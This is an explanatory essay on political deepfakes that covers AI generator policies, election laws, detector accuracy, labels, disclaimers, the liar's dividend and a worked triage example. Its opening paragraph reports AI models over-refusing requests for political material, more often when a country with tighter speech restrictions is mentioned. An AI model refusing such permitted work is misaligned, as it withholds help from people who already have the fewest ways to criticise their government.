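Refusals may also affect some countries more than others. The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026) found that AI models refused to produce political material more often when the request mentioned a country with tighter restrictions on speech. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, studied requests for political material in general, not deepfakes. But the pattern suggests that a vague instruction to be careful with politics could most hinder people who already have the fewest ways to criticize their government.

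Andrew Cuomo made AI videos of himself, and a candidate who speaks only English might want to appear in an ad speaking Spanish. A ban on all images of candidates would block both uses, but a rule requiring the candidate's consent would allow them. The translated ad is a fabrication in that the candidate never spoke those words, so a mark on the file would still be useful.

OpenAI instead bars campaigns from using its tools to create or distribute mass messaging for or against a candidate, whether true or false. Campaigns may use the tools for translation, planning and internal briefings, and OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also allows help with speeches and scripts that a person will deliver. The ban on mass messaging covers an honest video about Calder's voting record if a campaign intends to send it to thousands of voters. It may miss the false subsidy clip, which on its face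 takes no side.

### Models that anyone can download

These rules apply only to people who use a company's service. OpenAI's filters are separate from the image generator and check what goes into it and what comes out. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can run it without such filters. Llama's terms of use ban disinformation, but Meta cannot check each request made on a private computer.

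The ADL, an organization that fights antisemitism, also found weak safeguards against antisemitic and dangerous content when it tested 17 open-source language models. It did not test political images, so it is uncertain how weak the safeguards against deepfakes are.

This limits what any safeguard can achieve, but stricter rules should still reduce casual fakes, because many people who would make a misleading clip on impulse will use whichever app is on their phone. The rules should reduce organized fakes less, because a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded campaign will not be deterred. The Slovak and New Hampshire fakes do not look casual, since somebody seems to have timed them carefully.

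### Whether the law covers a mundane misstatement

By the 2024 election, sixteen American states had passed laws on AI in elections, and many required a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to a vote, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Such laws can cover mundane fakes, since a false statement about subsidies deceives voters just as a false scandal does, but whether they do depends on their wording. For example, a law that requires harm to the candidate's reputation would probably miss Calder's slightly wrong subsidy rate.

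Texas's 2019 deepfake law covers videos made to deceive and published within 30 days of an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It doesn't require the content to be shocking. But the video of Talarico singing appeared in June and Paxton's ad later in the summer, so both fell outside the 30 days before the November vote. The law also covers only video, so it wouldn't apply to an audio recording like the Slovak one.

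Laws that require marks are broader because they apply to AI-generated material whatever it shows. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires large AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. Norden told Hendrix that the act does not require marks that other companies' tools can read. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) found that most chatbots do not look for the marks.

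The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also began to apply in August 2026. Providers of generators must mark their output in a machine-detectable form, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A dull fake clip of a politician misstating a tax rate meets that definition as easily as a fake scandal does. The disclosure duty is lighter for obvious satire and does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes the tax clip as a prank and posts it to friends may not have to tell them it is fake.

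## What the evidence implies for detection, labels and fact-checks

Some deceptive fakes get past generators' safeguards, and people make others with tools that have none, so platforms and fact-checkers have to decide which to look for, label and correct first. The experiments on belief suggest focusing on plausible fakes and leaving absurd ones to viewers, who catch many of them unaided. This mostly makes sense for labels, which work by changing what people believe. But plausible fakes are also harder to find and check, and a label does little about a clip that hurts a politician even among people who already doubt it.

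### What a label can add

The formula for a fake's damage used p for the share of viewers who believe it, B for the average damage per believer and U for the average damage per other viewer. If a label lowers the share of believers from p to q, then:

damage prevented = viewers who see the label × (p − q) × (B − U)

A label on a fake clip changes nothing for people who saw the clip before the label was added, or who would have doubted the clip anyway. Labels therefore help most when many people have not yet seen the clip, most of them would believe it, and believing it would change their opinions a lot.

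If a label cut belief in either kind of Pelosi clip to 10% of viewers, belief would fall by about 60 percentage points for the plausible clip (69.6 − 10) and about 29 for the implausible ones (38.5 − 10). If B − U were the same for both, the label on the plausible clip would prevent about twice as much damage.

The case for concentrating on plausible fakes depends on B − U. The plausible Pelosi clip was harmless, so labeling it would prevent almost nothing. An implausible fake can deserve a label more, because each person who does believe it may lose more respect for the politician.

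The larger problem is that even a label that convinced every viewer a fake was false would not reduce U, the damage among people who don't believe it. Suppose that 5% of viewers believe an absurd fake and lower their rating of the politician by 10 points, while the rest lower it by 2. The label would cut the average loss from 2.4 points to 2, or by about a sixth. If 70% believe a plausible fake and lower their rating by 4 points, while the rest lower it by 1, the same label would cut the average loss from 3.1 points to 1, or by about two thirds. The fact-check of the Pelosi and Buma videos lowered belief without repairing either reputation, which fits the idea that some damage doesn't depend on belief.

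Showing a doubted but damaging fake to fewer people does help. A platform can stop recommending the clip or remove it, which prevents damage among believers and disbelievers alike. The argument about U is therefore a reason not to expect a label to be enough, but detecting absurd fakes still matters because a platform has to find them before it can hide them. Hiding clips has a bigger downside than labelling them, though, because many absurd fakes are satire.

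### How detectors perform on real posts

Detection software does much worse on material from social media than on laboratory test sets. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector that their company, BitMind, sells. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set containing fakes that circulated online in 2024, it caught 224 of 385 fakes (58%) and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 real videos (14%). When they set the detector to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. With the same 1% limit for real images, it caught 58% of fake images.

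The results for political material are similar. *Fit for Purpose?* tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. Journalists or fact-checkers had already verified each item as fake or real. Calling every item fake would have been correct for 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools and none of the three commercial video tools did better.

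A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to miss fakes or to flag real items. Reality Defender, the best image tool, was right 93.5% of the time, and its published error rates imply that it missed 11 of 199 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 real images. Hive Moderation's video tool missed 93 of 141 fakes. The paper's text describes Hive as prone to calling real videos fake, but its figures only fit a tool prone to calling fake videos real. The false alarm rates are rough because the tests included so few real items.

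Chrysidis and colleagues ran a much larger test on about 21,700 images from X, half AI-generated and half real pictures with misleading captions. They compared three specialized detectors with three general AI models that can interpret images. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 69.9%. It caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. Gemma 3 caught 70% but wrongly flagged 31%.

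All six systems got worse on newer fakes. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the specialized detector RINE went from catching 75% of fakes to 39%, and Gemma went from 82% to 62%, while false alarms stayed about the same. Newer models may do better, and retraining helps. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of their video detector on clips from recent generators. The November 2025 version rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip 86% of the time, and the April 2026 version did so 94% of the time.

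Software, like people, may also have more trouble spotting plausible fakes. In one example from Chrysidis and colleagues, all three general models recognized an AI-generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag as fake, while all three specialized detectors missed it. The results were reversed for an ordinary-looking scene of Joe Biden. The researchers suggest that general models detect unlikely events, while specialized detectors pick up traces that generators leave in the pixels. These examples were hand-picked, so they only hint at a pattern. If the pattern is real, a platform that relies on a general model will tend to catch the fakes that its users would have caught anyway.

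Detectors can miss small edits. In another of Miyachi and Uys's tests, the detector at its normal setting caught every image that DALL·E 3 or FLUX had generated from scratch, but only 41% to 53% of images in which certain tools had replaced one part. It rated the edited images as more suspicious than real ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Mundane fakes may often be edits of this kind, like the enlarged crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad.

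### Why most flagged clips could be authentic

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for a generator that checks requests, because authentic clips vastly outnumber deceptive fakes. Suppose that 1 clip in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of authentic clips. Among 100,000 clips:

- Fakes flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Authentic clips flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
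- Share of flagged clips that are fake: 95 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.9%

BitMind's video detector is better than any in the tests above, but at its strict setting it would flag 24 fakes and 999 authentic clips, so about 2.3% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, a detector that catches 95% of fakes would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 authentic clip in 1,000.

The true proportion of fakes depends on which kind one is looking for. AI images are common in posts about elections, but most of them deceive nobody. Realistic fakes that would mislead voters may be rarer than 1 in 1,000.

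Detectors are far more useful after something else has narrowed the search. If users have reported 1,000 clips and 100 of them are fake, the same detector flags 95 fakes and 45 authentic clips, so two thirds of its flags are right. But users report what strikes them as odd. They would soon report a clip of a séance on the Senate floor, while a clip of Calder promising to close a hospital may stay among the other 99,000, where the detector's flags are nearly useless. Searching by subject would help more. A platform could run the detector only on widely shared clips that show a candidate in the last weeks of a campaign, and have people review what it flags.

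### What it takes to check an ordinary clip

A flag from a detector is only a reason to check a clip more closely. Absurd clips are usually easier to check than mundane ones. For example, the Senate records its sessions, so a fact-checker can compare a clip of Calder leading a séance there with the recording for that day. Dozens of senators and reporters would also have seen the séance if it had happened.

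Suppose instead that the clip shows Calder telling a dinner of party donors that the county hospital will close. The fact-checker can't dismiss the clip from its content alone, because politicians attend such dinners and hospitals close. They would have to check where she was that evening, look for other recordings, ask guests what they heard, and search for older footage that someone might have altered to make the clip. A denial from her office won't settle the question, because it would deny the remark even if the clip were real.

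A small change to something that really happened is easier to check if a full record exists. If Calder gave a speech on crop subsidies and the fake changes the rate from "four and a half" to "four", a fact-checker with the original video can settle the question in minutes. Without that video, a fact-checker can show that the real rate is four and a half, but not that Calder never misstated it. Campaigns could protect candidates cheaply by recording and publishing everything they say in public, though this wouldn't help with private conversations.

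Fact-checkers generally choose which claims to check by weighing how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do and whether they can reach a verdict. Mundane fakes are hard to reach a verdict on, and they often don't seem widespread or harmful enough to check until it is too late. The volunteers who write Community Notes on X seem to make similar choices.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos got fewer notes than misdescribed real footage (1.61 per post compared with 1.85). AI-generated videos and images also took longer to get their first note. Among videos with notes, 36% of the AI-generated ones had at least one note that volunteers of differing views agreed was helpful or unhelpful, compared with 30% of the misdescribed ones. This suggests that noticing a fake is a bigger obstacle than proving it is one. But the sample contains only posts that somebody noticed,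 so the ones that are hardest to prove may be missing from it.

Notes on misleading posts are less effective when they appear late. Chrysidis and colleagues cite X's own early tests, in which people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. They also cite a later analysis that found no significant fall in engagement across the platform, probably because notes came too late.

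### What labels change

Labels make people believe a fake less. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI images, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. They showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. The labels lowered belief in the post's claim by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

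The wording of the label mattered somewhat. In the earlier experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one saying that someone had manipulated it lowered belief by 0.27. In the later experiment, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of misleading people lowered belief the most, by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. A platform can apply an AI-only label automatically when software finds a provenance mark, but someone has to judge the content before the platform can call it misleading, and for a mundane clip that judgement takes the most work.

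Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief in the post's claim, not opinions of the people shown. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) came closer to measuring reputational damage in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their second experiment, 275 Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a video in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. The video was either a real performance by an actor or a deepfake. Before watching, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

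| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

In a comparison group, noise drowned out the confession and the average was −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got this warning agreed that the video was fake, but more than half of those 52 still called Carter guilty because of what it showed. Participants who got the warning also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the comparison group did.

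This is weaker evidence that a label cannot undo a fake than it looks, because the situation was artificial. Carter was invented for the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Someone who reads about an official and then sees a bribery video may reasonably guess that the story is about a corrupt official, despite the warning. The researchers acknowledge that the framing could explain part of the result.

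Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain more information. Participants read four statements about a hit-and-run, including one by a local politician, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named him as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false lowered their belief in his guilt, but it stayed higher than among people who saw no video. This fake is also closer to a mundane one, since it shows an unknown woman talking on a podcast and the politician never appears.

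Forgetting the label seems to be a smaller problem, at least at first. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or fake. The fake statements ranged from the plausible, such as advice to keep wearing masks, to the outlandish, such as a proposal to rename the White House. Soon after watching, the participants, most of them young, remembered 93.8% of the fake statements as fake and 84.2% of the real ones as real.

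A label that only identifies AI as the author may not weaken an argument. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for or against a policy. The text moved their support by 9.74 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody, although 92% believed the label. Judging a reasoned argument without regard to its author is sensible, but it means that an AI label will probably not protect readers from an invented statistic in a persuasive text, whereas correcting the figure might.

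### Disclaimers on campaign ads

A label on a campaign ad can also change opinions of the candidate who paid for it. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, with or without an AI disclaimer. Scott Brennen, who led the work, said the labels hurt candidates who used AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

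The political consultants' foundation whose test found that AI disclaimers make voters more sceptical also tried a false disclaimer, on an ad made without AI. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the researchers made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral candidate from the same script, one without AI and one using it for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

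Approval of the message fell sharply when the AI disclaimer appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers also paid closer attention from that point on. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many people never noticed those in small type. People who were less familiar with technology lost more trust.

The consultants have an interest in lighter disclosure rules, and Campaigns & Elections does not report the number of participants or the size of the drop. Still, the result makes sense, because viewers cannot tell from the on-screen disclaimer whether AI drew the background or invented the opponent's words, and they have to treat both the same way. A disclaimer that stated what was fabricated, such as "Senator Calder never said this", would be more useful and would not penalize a candidate who had used AI to clean up the sound.

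### The cost of doubting real clips

Training people to notice absurd content does not help them spot a plausible fake. Teaching them that even an ordinary clip may be false would help, but it would give them equal reason to doubt every authentic clip they see.

Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning lowered belief in Carter's guilt by 1.41 points among people who saw the deepfake, but also by 0.69 points among people who saw the real confession. If a one-point drop matters equally in both cases, the warning does more harm than good once people see more than about two real confessions for every fake one (1.41 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 2). That ratio is very uncertain because each group had only about 40 people, but authentic clips outnumber fakes by far more than two to one.

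General warnings do not seem to improve people's judgement. In a British experiment that Hedrih (2024) describes in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake.

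A false accusation can also make an authentic clip less credible, even a dull one. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talked about climate policy. Some then read a forged fact-check that called it a deepfake or said it contained errors. Both versions made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later, but support for the policy did not change. Platforms that label clips automatically could cause the same harm, because most of the labels in the base-rate example would also be false accusations.

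Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling true stories false. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe five studies of this "liar's dividend", conducted between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remark about race or gender, from a video or a text. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story false and said that there is so much misinformation that nobody can know what is true. In one study, 44% of people who read about the scandal opposed the politician, and the false denial reduced this to between 32% and 34%. It also worked on supporters of the other party. The researchers mostly found no benefit when the scandal was on video.

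Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, alongside a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

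The two findings differ less than they seem to. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points, and much of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing rather than the benefit of lying. The politicians were also strangers to the German participants, whereas some of the Americans had seen the older clips before and had good reason to think them real.

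It is unclear how large the liar's dividend is for video today. Schiff and colleagues' data predate the current video generators, and their latest study showed signs that the dividend might grow as people learn more about deepfakes. They also found some evidence that a fact-check can remove it, so fact-checkers should spend some of their time confirming authentic clips, especially surprising ones, which people are most inclined to reject.

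### Ranking three fakes

Suppose a fact-checking team finds three fake clips of Senator Calder and has time to deal with only one. In the first, she tells a private dinner that the county hospital will close. In the second, she baptizes a goat on the steps of the Capitol. In the third, she gives a crop subsidy rate that is half a point too low. The table uses invented figures and assumes that a label halves the share of people who believe a clip, a somewhat larger effect than Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warnings achieved.

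| | Hospital | Goat | Subsidy rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers still to come | 200,000 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Share who would believe it | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Points lost per believer (B) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Points lost per other viewer (U) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total damage without a label | 680,000 | 760,000 | 35,000 |
| Damage a label prevents | 240,000 | 180,000 | 17,500 |

The goat clip does the most damage, but labeling the hospital clip prevents more damage (200,000 × 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 240,000) than labeling the goat clip (400,000 × 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 180,000). The subsidy clip comes last by a wide margin, even though it is the most believable of the three, because few people will see it and it hardly changes anyone's opinion.

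Which story the team should check first depends on whether it can reach a verdict. It can settle the goat story in minutes, since the Capitol steps are public and full of cameras. If it has only an even chance of establishing by lunch what Calder said at a private dinner, the expected benefit of checking the hospital clip falls from 240,000 points to 120,000, and the goat story, at 180,000, should come first. The hospital clip should come first only if the chance of success is above 75% (180,000 ÷ 240,000).

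A platform could also stop recommending the goat clip. If that halved the clip's remaining audience, it would prevent 380,000 points of damage, twice as much as the label would. Halving the audience of the hospital clip would prevent 340,000, but until somebody had checked it, the platform might be suppressing a genuine recording of a senator's plans. A sensible plan is to label the goat clip at once, stop recommending it unless it is plainly satire, and spend the rest of the morning checking the hospital clip. The subsidy clip can wait unless farmers are about to sign contracts based on the wrong rate.
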